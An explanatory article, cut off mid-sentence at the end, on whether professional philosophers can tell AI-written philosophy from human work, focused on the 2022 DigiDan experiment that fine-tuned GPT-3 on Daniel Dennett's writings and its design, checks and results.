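# Whether experts can tell AI-written philosophy from human work

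## What is being tested, and why philosophy is a hard case

Since 2022, researchers have tested how professional philosophers respond to philosophical texts written by computer programs. In some tests the philosophers try to pick out the human author's text from machine imitations, and in others they judge only how good a text is. Experts do better than chance at identifying the human author, but by less than one might expect. In the best-known test, which Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) describe in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, specialists on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett picked out his real answers from machine imitations about half the time. Identifying the author and judging quality are separate tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

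### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, common strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a starting text (the prompt), the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can write a sentence or a whole essay this way. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so asking the same question twice tends to produce different answers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on hundreds of billions of words from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Some philosophers credit such systems with human-like capacities, while others see only shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner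 (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace this dispute to much older disagreements about language and cognition.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a chosen body of text, such as the works of one author. It adjusts the model's existing parameters, so the output blends patterns the model had already learned with those of the new text. Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works and called the result DigiDan. Such training gives the model an author's style and favourite themes but not a list of his opinions, and DigiDan sometimes wrote things in Dennett's style that Dennett would never have endorsed.

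DigiDan dates from March 2022, so it doesn't show what models can do now. Strohmaier (2026) notes in *AI for Philosophy* that developers have since moved beyond training on text alone, and he cites a system that disproved a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a new model that reportedly solved many open mathematical problems. The philosopher Oliver Laas takes this release as his starting point in *Filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("On the automation of philosophy").

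### Three verdicts on one text

An expert may have to make any of three judgements about a philosophical text. Source identification means saying who or what wrote it. Quality judgement means saying how good it is as philosophy, whoever wrote it. Acceptance means deciding whether a journal should publish it. These verdicts can easily differ, as some invented cases show.

Whether experts mistake a text for human work, whether it is good philosophy, and whether a referee would recommend publishing it are separate questions. A fine-tuned model might write a paragraph on free will, full of a famous author's pet metaphors, that specialists take for the author's own even though its second sentence assumes the conclusion. Another model might produce a new counterexample to a respected theory of knowledge that holds up, but in prose so formulaic that every reader recognizes it as machine-written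 by the second paragraph. A referee might find no fault in the reasoning of a careful manuscript on promising and still recommend rejection because a 1994 article already made the point.

Whether readers accept a philosophical text can also depend on who wrote it, and for better reasons than prejudice. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), published on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession, argues that expert human authorship is some evidence that a text's view deserves thought, and better evidence than machine authorship would be, even if the two texts matched word for word. A journal's name on an article is similar evidence, because it shows that several experts have already found the article worthy. Laas gives a different reason, which applies to questions about how to live. Readers can take Epicurus's statement that pleasure is the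 meaning of life as the lived experience of a similar creature, whereas the same sentence from ChatGPT reflects patterns in training data.

The argument about evidence matters most to readers who cannot check a text for themselves. Someone who has understood a proof has little need for anyone to vouch for it. But philosophy offers few such proofs, so the author's standing is still some evidence even after a careful reading.

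Because the philosophical quality of machine output is difficult to measure directly, Schwitzgebel and colleagues used distinguishability as what they call an "indirect quality measure". If experts struggle to tell the machine's text from the work of one of the world's best-known philosophers, that gives some indication that the machine's text is good. This assumes that the judges recognise better philosophy and credit it to the human. If they do, a failure to tell the texts apart suggests that no large gap in quality was visible. A success shows much less, because the judges may have noticed a tell, a surface feature such as a habit of punctuation that reveals a text's origin without bearing on its quality. A judge who expects machines to write better than people would also undermine the inference, because they might credit the better philosophy to the machine.

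A blind quality judgement withholds who or what wrote the text so that this knowledge can't bias the rating. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated 951 short critiques of argumentative texts, about half of them model-written. They hid the source because it was an obvious confounder, but they concede that it was often obvious anyway when a language model had written a critique, so hiding the source doesn't guarantee that the judge is unaware of it.

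The 2026 *AI Philosophy Competition*, by contrast, accepts only essays that are primarily AI-generated. The judges, a committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, know this, so guesses about whether a human or an AI wrote an essay can't bias the ranking. The contest can show which AI essay the committee likes best, but it offers no direct comparison with human work because it includes no human essays.

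### Judging without an answer key

Most philosophical claims can't be tested the way we can test whether a chess program wins or a compound causes cancer. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method exists for settling it, yet people can still make progress by debating arguments. Their prime examples are ethics, free will and consciousness. The Riemann hypothesis is unsolved but not conceptual, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof.

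Experts can, on their account, judge arguments more reliably than conclusions, especially when they know what the argument is replying to. Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true, but an expert who knows that a utilitarian has restricted the theory to finite cases can easily see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness doesn't apply.

One item in their dataset is an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", a step that many philosophers think impossible. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since the premise is only about what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because for the argument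 to work it has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, three raters gave the bad critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the good one 0.95, 1 and 1. The example is a favourable one, since the trap is small and logical, but it shows that experts can have more than taste to rely on even without an answer key.

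Philosophers have begun to try checking arguments with software. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that breaks philosophical work into arguments with stated premises and uses Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to check those that have been put into formal language. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises as formalised, but not that the premises are true or that the formal version captures what the author meant. The argument about Aunt Dahlia is valid, so a proof checker would accept it without settling whether it bridges "is" and "ought".

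Some areas of philosophy allow more of this checking than others. Strohmaier counts decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics among the most promising areas for AI-driven work because results there can be verified, and he grants that other parts of philosophy do not allow determinate conclusions. He also says that there is not yet a well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem, a remark that carries some weight because he is optimistic about the technology. The mathematical results are not a direct measure of philosophical ability either. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, concedes that the right ways of reasoning may differ depending on whether answers can be verified.

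Most philosophy has no answer key, so people have to judge the work. Individual experts give verdicts, and journals use peer review, in which other specialists assess a manuscript before publication. An argument also earns credit by surviving critics' objections, but this can take decades, and a new AI-written essay has not had that time. These are all human judgements, so if a panel of philosophers unfairly dismisses an AI-written essay, there is no independent test to reveal the error.

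The standard may also shift during the test. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues had 16 philosophy scholars assess anonymised philosophical responses and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars grew more familiar with the technology, they increasingly granted its formal competence but narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession. The scholars may have learned to see what the machine texts lacked, or they may have raised their standard because the machines had met it, and philosophy has no answer key that would show which.

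### Turing's imitation game and tests on fixed texts

All these tests descend from a game that the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think. In its first form, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who questions both and receives typed answers so that their voices don't identify them. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then lets a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often. Later accounts, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* and Proudfoot's (2024) *The Turing Test*, describe a simpler version, in which the interrogator converses with one human and one machine and has to tell them apart.

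Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. With two players, guessing alone gives 50 per cent. The percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges are part of the prediction, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can adjust them without changing the test. The machine must still withstand questioning by someone who knows that one of the two players is a machine.

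Turing pointed out that examiners already play a version of this game. In a viva voce, an oral examination, they try to discover whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Because each question builds on the previous answer, the candidate can't easily rely on prepared replies.

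In a test on fixed texts, the judge cannot ask what a phrase means, press a weak step or change the subject without warning. The human player in Turing's game tries to be recognised, but the human author of a fixed text gives the judge no such help. Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that, for these reasons, their experiment was not a Turing test. They assume that Dennett experts would have recognised DigiDan as a machine in a proper conversation, partly because GPT-3 could take account of only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words. The judge of a fixed text can, however, reread it and compare passages side by side. Fixed texts are also closer to ordinary life, where a referee or a newspaper reader can rarely question the author.

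Researchers score such tests in two ways. In a forced choice, the judge picks which of several texts is the human one, and the score is compared with the chance rate, the share of correct answers expected from guessing. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (Strasser 2023) explains that the Dennett experiment offered five options, so its chance rate was 20 per cent. In the other kind of test, the judge labels each text as human or machine, and can mistake either one for the other. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite a study by Catherine Gao and others in which scientists took 32 per cent of machine-written abstracts for human work and 14 per cent of human abstracts for machine work. The second figure is the false positive rate, which is the one that matters to an honest author suspected of using AI. A forced choice cannot provide a usable false positive rate,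 because the judge knows beforehand that exactly one of the texts is human.

### Who counts as an expert

Much of the early research used ordinary readers. Strasser describes work by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues in which participants judged whether short stories, news articles and recipes were written by a human or an AI. They were right 58 per cent of the time with GPT-2, an older model, and 50 per cent of the time with GPT-3, the same as chance. Schwitzgebel and colleagues sought judges who knew the material, because people without special training might do far worse than experts and recipes are more formulaic than philosophy.

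"Expert" covers people with different skills. A specialist on one author has read that author at length and knows their positions, examples and turns of phrase. Dennett or Strasser nominated 25 such people for the Dennett experiment. They were well suited to judging whether Dennett wrote a paragraph, but had no special authority on whether the paragraph was right.

Trained philosophers have graduate education in the subject, usually hold a post in it, and can assess arguments by known or unknown authors. This group includes the scholars in Meng's study and the competition's judges. They may be excellent critics of an essay on free will and still not know whether Dennett would have put it that way.

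A referee is a philosopher, normally chosen for knowing the topic, who assesses a manuscript for a journal editor and whose verdict influences whether it is accepted. Referees have to consider whether a paper is novel and how it fits with the existing literature, which a judge of one isolated paragraph can ignore. Nobody tells referees that the submissions include AI-written work, whereas judges in a forced-choice test know that one of the texts is AI-written. Strohmaier reports, however, that philosophy journals now receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers.

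## How the Dennett experiment was built

Before making DigiDan, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel built several pilot models, which they describe in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on Immanuel Kant's works in English translation, on posts from Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, and on roughly half of Dennett's publications. These pilots ran on Curie, a version of GPT-3 about a tenth the size of Davinci, the full version they later used for DigiDan.

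### The pilots and the choice of Dennett

The Kant model mainly helped settle technical matters, such as how to arrange the training text and how often to run through it. Schwitzgebel published output from the blog model in *Two Robot-Generated Splintered Mind Posts* (2021), for which he supplied the titles and the model wrote the posts. One post describes two choices between a richer and a poorer country, with the murders in the rich country the first time and in the poor country the second, but draws a single conclusion that fits only the second choice. Schwitzgebel told readers that the two posts were the best of nine, so they were better than the model's typical output. The Dennett test was meant to avoid that kind of selection.

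The first Dennett models' answers varied in quality. Strasser and colleagues judged informally that the better ones came close to what a first-year student might write when asked to describe Dennett's views. Curie without fine-tuning did much worse on the same prompts.

Dennett suited the project partly because he was alive and could comment on the answers. He had also written about artificial intelligence for decades, and his large output gave the researchers plenty of training text. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* reports that he gave his permission. The researchers agreed not to publish any of the model's text without his consent. They did not let outsiders use the model, DigiDan, so other researchers could not ask it their own questions and can examine only the forty answers that the judges saw.

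### Training DigiDan

On 11 March 2022, Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned Davinci on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett, about three million tokens. The source files included scanned PDFs, web pages and Word documents. The researchers removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand because they expected a model trained on them to produce recognisably non-human text. They cut the corpus into 1,828 segments averaging roughly 1,200 words.

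OpenAI's fine-tuning tool took pairs of texts, each made up of a prompt and the completion that should follow it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues left the prompts blank and used segments of Dennett's writing as the completions. The model was therefore trained to continue Dennett's prose and had no special training in answering questions. In a pilot, they had used each segment as the prompt for the next to give the model more context, but this did not noticeably improve the answers.

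The training ran through the corpus four times, the standard recommendation. More passes bring a model closer to its training text, but too many cause overfitting, in which the model adjusts so closely to a small body of text that it loses some of its original general ability. Matthew Crosby, who did the programming, had used only one or two passes for the blog model because the blog was so small. He wanted posts that felt like Schwitzgebel's without closely resembling any of his actual posts.

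This procedure gave Dennett's recent work no more weight than his early work. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) describes such a replica as a snapshot or an average of what a person has written over time. This matters for Dennett because he changed his mind about whether machines have beliefs. When a reader suggested giving recent texts priority, Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that weighting a small corpus too heavily can make the results unstable.

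### The prompt and the temperature

To get an answer, the researchers typed "Interviewer:" and the question, then "Dennett:" on a new line, and the model continued the text. In a printed interview, a speaker's words usually follow their name and a colon, so this format makes an answer in Dennett's voice a likely continuation.

The prompt was plain by the team's own standards. In the pilots, Strasser and colleagues had found that the prompt's wording affected quality more than anything else, and they had prepared introductions on particular topics using excerpts from real interviews with Dennett. The test used none of these introductions, so it may have understated what DigiDan could do.

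They also kept OpenAI's default settings, including a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program picks that token with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 69, 26 and 5 per cent. At 0.25 the first token gets 94 per cent and the third almost never appears.

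In the pilots, low temperatures seemed to make the model worse at imitating a careful writer. Near zero, it got stuck in repetitive phrasing. At 0.25 and 0.4, it more often gave bland, evasive answers, such as ones that opened by saying the question had no easy answer. The researchers also left the penalties for repeating words at zero, since a philosopher discussing consciousness has good reason to repeat that word.

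### Ten questions and fifty answers

The questions covered topics such as God, free will, animal pain and the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. Dennett answered first, in 40 to 122 words per question, so he couldn't adjust his answers to the machine's, but he knew they were for the experiment. In the comments on Schwitzgebel's *Results* (2022), the blog post that first reported the findings, P.D. Magnus wondered whether Dennett would have answered differently in an ordinary interview. Schwitzgebel granted that knowing the purpose might have influenced Dennett. Another reader pointed out that most people know Dennett from his books and papers, where he quips less than he did here.

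The researchers then put each question to DigiDan until they had four usable answers. Length could have shown which answers were the model's, so they matched it to Dennett's. They cut the model's text at the first full stop after it reached X minus 5 words, where X was the number of words in Dennett's answer, and discarded any answer that ended before that point. They also discarded answers containing the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", because a model given the start of an interview may finish its answer early and write the next question itself, which would have been an obvious sign of a machine.

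For example, Dennett's answer to the free will question has 40 words, so each of DigiDan's four answers ends at the first full stop from the 35th word on, which makes them between 37 and 42 words long. The answers still differ in structure. Dennett wrote a complete short answer with a closing joke. One of DigiDan's answers mentions different types of freedom but ends after describing only one. A careful reader might notice that DigiDan's text had no real ending and could be the opening of a longer one.

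Finally, the researchers made the punctuation uniform by replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones and single marks with double ones, and by giving all dashes the same form. This was sensible, since one blog reader later said he had tried to identify Dennett's answers by their dashes.

Three days after publishing *Results*, Schwitzgebel added a note saying that three of the forty machine answers broke the length rule. Two were too long and one was two words too short. He reported that leaving out the three questions affected would not materially change the results.

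### Whether the researchers cherry-picked

Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that they collected the answers without cherry-picking, which holds up as far as quality goes. They took the first four answers that met the mechanical criteria, regardless of quality, including some that clearly hurt the machine's chances. Anyone picking answers to fool experts would have rejected one on free will, in which DigiDan announces that *Freedom Evolves*, a book Dennett published in 2003, will appear next year.

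However, the researchers did select by length, and more heavily than the early report suggests. In *Results*, Schwitzgebel says the criteria excluded about a third of all answers. The later paper reports that two of the questions took 16 and 22 attempts. The researchers kept only eight of those 38 answers and discarded 30. Even if every answer to the other eight questions had been usable, they would have discarded 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent.

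The forty answers are therefore a fair sample only of DigiDan's longer answers. If the model's shorter answers tended to be weaker, the length rule removed some of its worst work and made the judges' task harder. But without the rule, many judges could have ruled out an answer just because it was much shorter than the rest, and the test would have measured little about philosophy or style. The rule was reasonable, but it prevents us from using the results to estimate how often a single question to DigiDan would have produced a convincing answer.

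The answers were not selected for quality. One reader of *Results* suggested having an expert pick the best quarter of them, and guessed that the other experts would then barely have beaten chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their success rate would probably have fallen, but doubted that it would have fallen to chance.

### The judges and their tasks

Schwitzgebel and colleagues analysed responses from 425 people: the 25 Dennett experts, 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's blog, and 98 ordinary participants with college degrees. They recruited the last group through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

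Experts and blog readers took essentially the same quiz. For each of the ten questions, they saw five answers in random order and picked the one they thought was Dennett's. They then rated each answer from one to five on how closely it resembled something Dennett might say. In *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), the post that recruited the blog readers, Schwitzgebel told them that one answer to each question was Dennett's and the other four came from GPT-3. He estimated the quiz would take about 20 minutes. He offered no payment in the post, but readers could get their score by email.

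Of the blog readers who took the test, 57 per cent reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64 per cent said they had read more than 100 pages of Dennett, so they were far from a general audience. They were also volunteers, and people who expected to do well or enjoyed such puzzles may have been more likely to take part.

The Prolific participants answered five questions instead of ten. Most of them probably didn't know Dennett's work, so the instructions asked them to find the answer of "the actual human philosopher" instead of Dennett's answer. The other four answers were written by a computer program trained on that philosopher's works. To encourage care, the researchers promised an extra dollar to anyone who got at least three questions right, which someone guessing at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of doing.

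The correct answer was the same for everyone, but the two instructions called for different kinds of evidence. An expert can reject a human-sounding answer because Dennett would not have held that view. A Prolific participant who knows nothing about Dennett can only judge which answer seems to come from a person. Any gap between the groups could therefore come from knowledge of Dennett, training in philosophy or the wording of the task, and the design cannot separate these.

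An answer can also deserve a high rating without being a good pick, because the ratings measure how well it fits Dennett's career as a whole, while the picks concern what he wrote on one occasion late in life. One blog reader gave the example of the answer about *Freedom Evolves*. The reader argued that it was a hopeless guess at what Dennett had just written, because the book was almost twenty years old, but that it deserved the top rating as something Dennett might say, because he probably had said it in about 2002. Schwitzgebel accepted the point.

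### What the researchers expected

Before the test, Strasser and Schwitzgebel predicted that the Dennett experts would get at least 80 per cent right on average and do substantially better than the ordinary participants. In their paper on the pilots, Strasser and colleagues called it "less clear" whether people without expertise could tell GPT-3 from a real philosopher.

The researchers predicted 80 per cent based on their own judgement, after months of reading the models' output, good and bad. They knew of no published attempt to fine-tune a language model on a philosopher's complete works, so they had no earlier results to work from. The experts' actual score of about half is surprising relative to the prediction, but the prediction was based on little more than the researchers' experience with the pilots.

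### Checks for copying

The test would have meant little if DigiDan had copied sentences from Dennett's books, because the experts would have been choosing among passages Dennett wrote. Copying was a natural worry, and Dennett himself told Vice that GPT-3 was "a sort of automatic plagiarist".

Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked whether the machine had copied its answers from the training corpus. They first ran the answers through Turnitin, which universities use to detect plagiarism by comparing a text with a large database. It found 5 per cent overall similarity and no matches to works in the corpus. They then searched the corpus for strings of six or more words that also occurred in DigiDan's answers and found 21, most of them stock phrases. Six words is a strict limit, since even a phrase as ordinary as "at the other end of the spectrum" would count. Schwitzgebel put the conclusion in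 the title of a blog post, *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022).

The direct search of the training texts is stronger evidence than the Turnitin check. Turnitin can match only texts in its database, so it may have found no matches to Dennett's books because it didn't have them. The direct search makes it very unlikely that DigiDan was stitching together whole sentences from the training texts.

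Neither check can rule out close paraphrase. A passage copied from Dennett with every sixth word changed would contain no matching string of six words, and a reworded argument or example from one of his books would also pass. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 was also trained on a large part of the web, which may have included interviews and web pages by Dennett that were not among the 15 books and 269 articles. The corpus search would miss anything the model reproduced from those, so only Turnitin could catch it. The answer about the forthcoming *Freedom Evolves* could have come from such a page.

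## What the judges got right and wrong

The 25 experts on Dennett on average picked his real answer to 5.08 of the ten questions, or 51 per cent. Guessing would give 20 per cent, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected at least 80 per cent. Blog readers scored almost as high as the experts. The ordinary participants, who answered only five questions, did barely better than chance.

| Measure | Average | Approximate 95% interval | Score from guessing |
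|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts (25) | 5.08 of 10 (51%) | 4.2 to 5.9 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Blog readers (302) | 4.81 of 10 (48%) | 4.6 to 5.0 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Ordinary participants (98) | 1.20 of 5 (24%) | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Experts' rating of Dennett's answers | 3.5 (scale 1 to 5) | – | – |
| Experts' rating of DigiDan's answers | 2.3 (scale 1 to 5) | – | – |

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average in 95 of 100 repeated studies. The intervals for experts and blog readers are derived from the one Schwitzgebel and colleagues report for the difference between the two groups, assuming scores varied about equally in both. The interval for ordinary participants is calculated as if each pick were independent and had a 24 per cent chance of being right, so it is probably a little too narrow. Even so, its lower end is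 almost exactly the score expected from guessing.

According to *Results*, no expert got all ten questions right, one got nine, and most got between three and eight. The interval for the experts implies a standard deviation of about two questions. If every expert had had a 50% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would have been about 1.6, so some experts were probably better at this than others.

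The ratings in the table are the preliminary ones from *Results*. On that scale, 3 meant "somewhat like what Dennett might say" and 4 meant "a lot like" it, so the experts found even Dennett's own answers only moderately typical of him. DigiDan's answers came closer to "a little like". The experts rated the answers to each question just after picking the one they thought was Dennett's, which may have led them to rate their pick more highly.

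### What 25 experts can establish

Twenty-five experts are enough to show that the researchers' prediction was wrong and to rule out guessing. The upper end of the interval for the experts' average score is about two questions below the predicted eight, and the lower end is about twice the chance score.

The study included too few experts to show whether specialising in Dennett helps. The experts beat the blog readers by 0.27 questions, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues give an interval of −0.59 to 1.13 for this difference. The experts may have had a real advantage of about one question in ten, or no advantage at all. Groups of this size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.2 questions, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that the groups were equally good. Many of the blog readers had also studied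 philosophy and read Dennett.

These intervals allow for chance in who took part but not in which questions the researchers asked. This matters because the experts' success rate ranged from 20 per cent on the hardest question to 80 per cent on the easiest. If we treat the ten questions as a random sample of those one could put to Dennett, the interval for the experts' average widens to at least 38 to 63 per cent. No such calculation can extend the result to other philosophers, because the test covered only Dennett. An author with a flatter style, or one who never joked, might have been easier or harder to pick out.

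### First names on the two easiest questions

The experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, picking Dennett's answer 80 per cent of the time on one and 76 per cent on the other. Dennett used first names in both answers, which was a clue that they were his. One blog reader, who scored five out of ten, commented under *Results* that he had noticed this near the end of the quiz. He reasoned that Dennett would use first names for people he knew, while a model trained on his books would use surnames, as books normally do.

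The researchers had standardised the dashes and quotation marks to prevent this kind of guess, but they couldn't have removed the first names without editing what Dennett wrote. Someone who has never read Dennett can use the first names as a clue, and they have no bearing on whether his remarks about Chalmers are good.

Without these two questions, the experts' average falls to 3.52 out of eight, or 44 per cent. This is still more than twice the chance rate, so first names can't explain most of their success. The lower figure also needs caution, because removing the easiest questions makes any test look harder. If we instead remove the questions about robots and free will, on which the experts did badly, the average rises to 57 per cent. We also don't know how many experts noticed the first names. They may have recognised Dennett's opinions of Chalmers and Fodor, which a specialist could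 well know.

### Robots with beliefs

The hardest question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, what that would take, and whether humans differ in some important way from a chess-playing machine, to which we might attribute beliefs only as a convenient fiction.

Dennett replied that we have already built "digital boxes of truths", but that these machines lack beliefs because they are not autonomous agents and can't act on them. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked this answer, the number we would expect from guessing.

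Eleven experts picked a DigiDan answer according to which some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, with a reference to the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. Another eight picked a DigiDan answer about the chess computer, according to which people are not separated from it by some wonderful extra kind of internal representation. One expert chose a vague answer about how difficult the project would be, and nobody chose the remaining answer.

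Both popular answers resemble the view for which Dennett is best known. His idea of the intentional stance was that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when this lets us predict its behaviour. For example, we predict a chess computer's next move by supposing that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Schwitzgebel notes in *Results* that Dennett could be read as readily attributing beliefs to machines in some of his early work, and Dennett also liked to cite Brooks. An expert looking for Dennett's well-known view of machines and belief would have found it among DigiDan's answers, because the answer Dennett himself gave was close to the opposite.

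In July 2022 Dennett told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added another sentence to his answer, because he does insist that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, whose behaviour we can predict from the intentional stance. The experts who rejected his answer because it conflicted with this view were wrong about who wrote it, so the scoring counts their picks as errors, but they understood Dennett quite well.

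The answer about internal representations was also one of the three that broke the length rule. The researchers had miscounted Dennett's words, so DigiDan's answer was longer than it should have been, which may have made it seem more carefully thought out.

### Free will and the joke

On free will, eight experts picked Dennett's answer and eleven picked one of DigiDan's. Dennett wrote that anyone who asks whether we have free will is already illustrating the answer, since they can ask for reasons and consider whether those reasons persuade them. He asked whether the reader would hate to lose that freedom, and ended with "We'd have to institutionalize you." The DigiDan answer mentions different types of freedom but stops after the first, the absence of physical constraint.

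As a prominent compatibilist, Dennett held that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists commonly open by distinguishing types of freedom, so the machine's answer fitted his position, but hundreds of other philosophers might say the same sort of thing. Schwitzgebel thought Dennett's answers to both questions had a cleverness and tightness that DigiDan's blander ones lacked.

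The comments under *Results* suggest that this cleverness didn't help more because some judges took a sudden joke as evidence of a human author, while others took it as evidence of a machine. One reader thought the line about having a baby looked as if a computer glitch had tacked it on. Another, who knew that GPT-3 tends to drift into neighbouring topics, took the sentence about institutionalising people for such a drift. Other readers identified Dennett by the same sentences, including one who had never heard of him but suspected that a computer couldn't link ideas in that way. These readers explained their choices after seeing the correct answers, so hindsight may have made their reasoning seem neater than it was.

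The result of a forced choice depends as much on the human author's text as on the machine's. If Dennett had written ten dull and orthodox summaries of his views, the experts might have found it easier or harder to tell them from DigiDan's answers. Schwitzgebel conceded that the noise was "not all on the GPT-3 side".

On the questions about robots and free will, the crude rule of eliminating every answer that contained "I think" would have worked better than the experts' judgment. One blog reader who reported getting eight out of ten may have relied partly on this rule. On both questions, three of DigiDan's four answers contain the phrase and Dennett's doesn't. The rule eliminates both of the answers that got eleven votes each from the experts. Someone who applied it and then guessed at random between the two remaining answers would be right half the time, whereas the experts were right in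 13 of their 50 picks on these questions, or 26 per cent.

These are also the only two questions on which more experts chose one of the machine's answers than chose Dennett's. That doesn't show that experts in general would prefer the machine's answer. If 19 people chose between two equally attractive answers, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 8 would occur about 65 per cent of the time. For the 11 to 5 split on robots, the figure is about 21 per cent. The results do show that experts had great trouble picking out Dennett's answers to these questions.

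### Answers the experts ruled out

Nine of DigiDan's forty answers fooled no expert, according to Schwitzgebel and colleagues. If the experts who missed Dennett's answer had chosen among the other four at random, only two or three would have gone unpicked. So even when experts got a question wrong, they were discriminating among the machine's answers. One of the nine was that the interviewer should build a robot that has to figure out what to do and then do it, which is fluent enough but explains almost nothing about belief.

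The experts could not have scored 51 per cent just by ruling out these nine answers. Someone who ruled them out and guessed among the rest would have scored between 24 and 29 per cent, depending on how the nine were spread over the questions. The experts also had to choose well among answers that at least one of their colleagues found convincing.

Knowing what Dennett believed may have helped the judges distinguish his answers from DigiDan's, but the quiz recorded only their picks and ratings, so we don't know how often it did. On the robot question, this knowledge probably misled them, because DigiDan's answers matched Dennett's published view better than his own reply did.

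Dennett told Vice that most of the forty answers were "pretty good", although a few were nonsense or obviously failed to grasp his views. He said he would sign a few of the best "without further ado". An expert who picked one of those correctly identified something Dennett would say, even though he hadn't written it. Nobody has published a list of the answers he would have signed, so we can't rescore the test to allow for this.

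The scores didn't capture the opposite reaction either. A blog reader commented under *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* that on some questions none of the five answers sounded like Dennett, or even like a human analytic philosopher. The quiz still required them to pick one. If asked to label the texts one at a time, such a reader would probably have called all five machine-written, including Dennett's own.

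### What 51 per cent means with five options

The experts scored 51 per cent on questions with five options, where random guessing would score 20 per cent rather than the 50 per cent of a coin toss. We can estimate what they would have scored with only two options, one by Dennett and one by DigiDan, but the estimate depends on what we assume about how they choose.

The simplest model supposes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If the judge knows it on a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among $m$ options on the rest, the expected score is

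$$P = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{P - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

With $P = 0.51$ and $m = 5$, this gives $k = (0.51 - 0.20)/0.80$, or about 0.39. The experts would have known the answer on 39 per cent of the questions and guessed on the rest. In a two-option test, they would again know 39 per cent and guess half of the remaining 61 per cent correctly, scoring about 69 per cent.

Of the 20 experts who missed Dennett's answer on robots, 11 chose the same machine answer, eight chose another, one chose a third and none chose the fourth. Blind guessing describes these choices poorly, because it would have spread them much more evenly. A judge who isn't sure usually has some impression of which answers are better, and may be strongly drawn to a wrong one.

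Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint light, allows for such partial impressions. Each answer gives the judge an impression of how much it sounds like Dennett, and the judge picks the answer with the strongest. The impressions vary randomly along a bell curve, but the curve for the real answer sits somewhat higher. The distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d prime"). A $d'$ of zero means that the judge can't tell the texts apart at all. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, give the standard formula for the chance of a correct pick among $m$ options:

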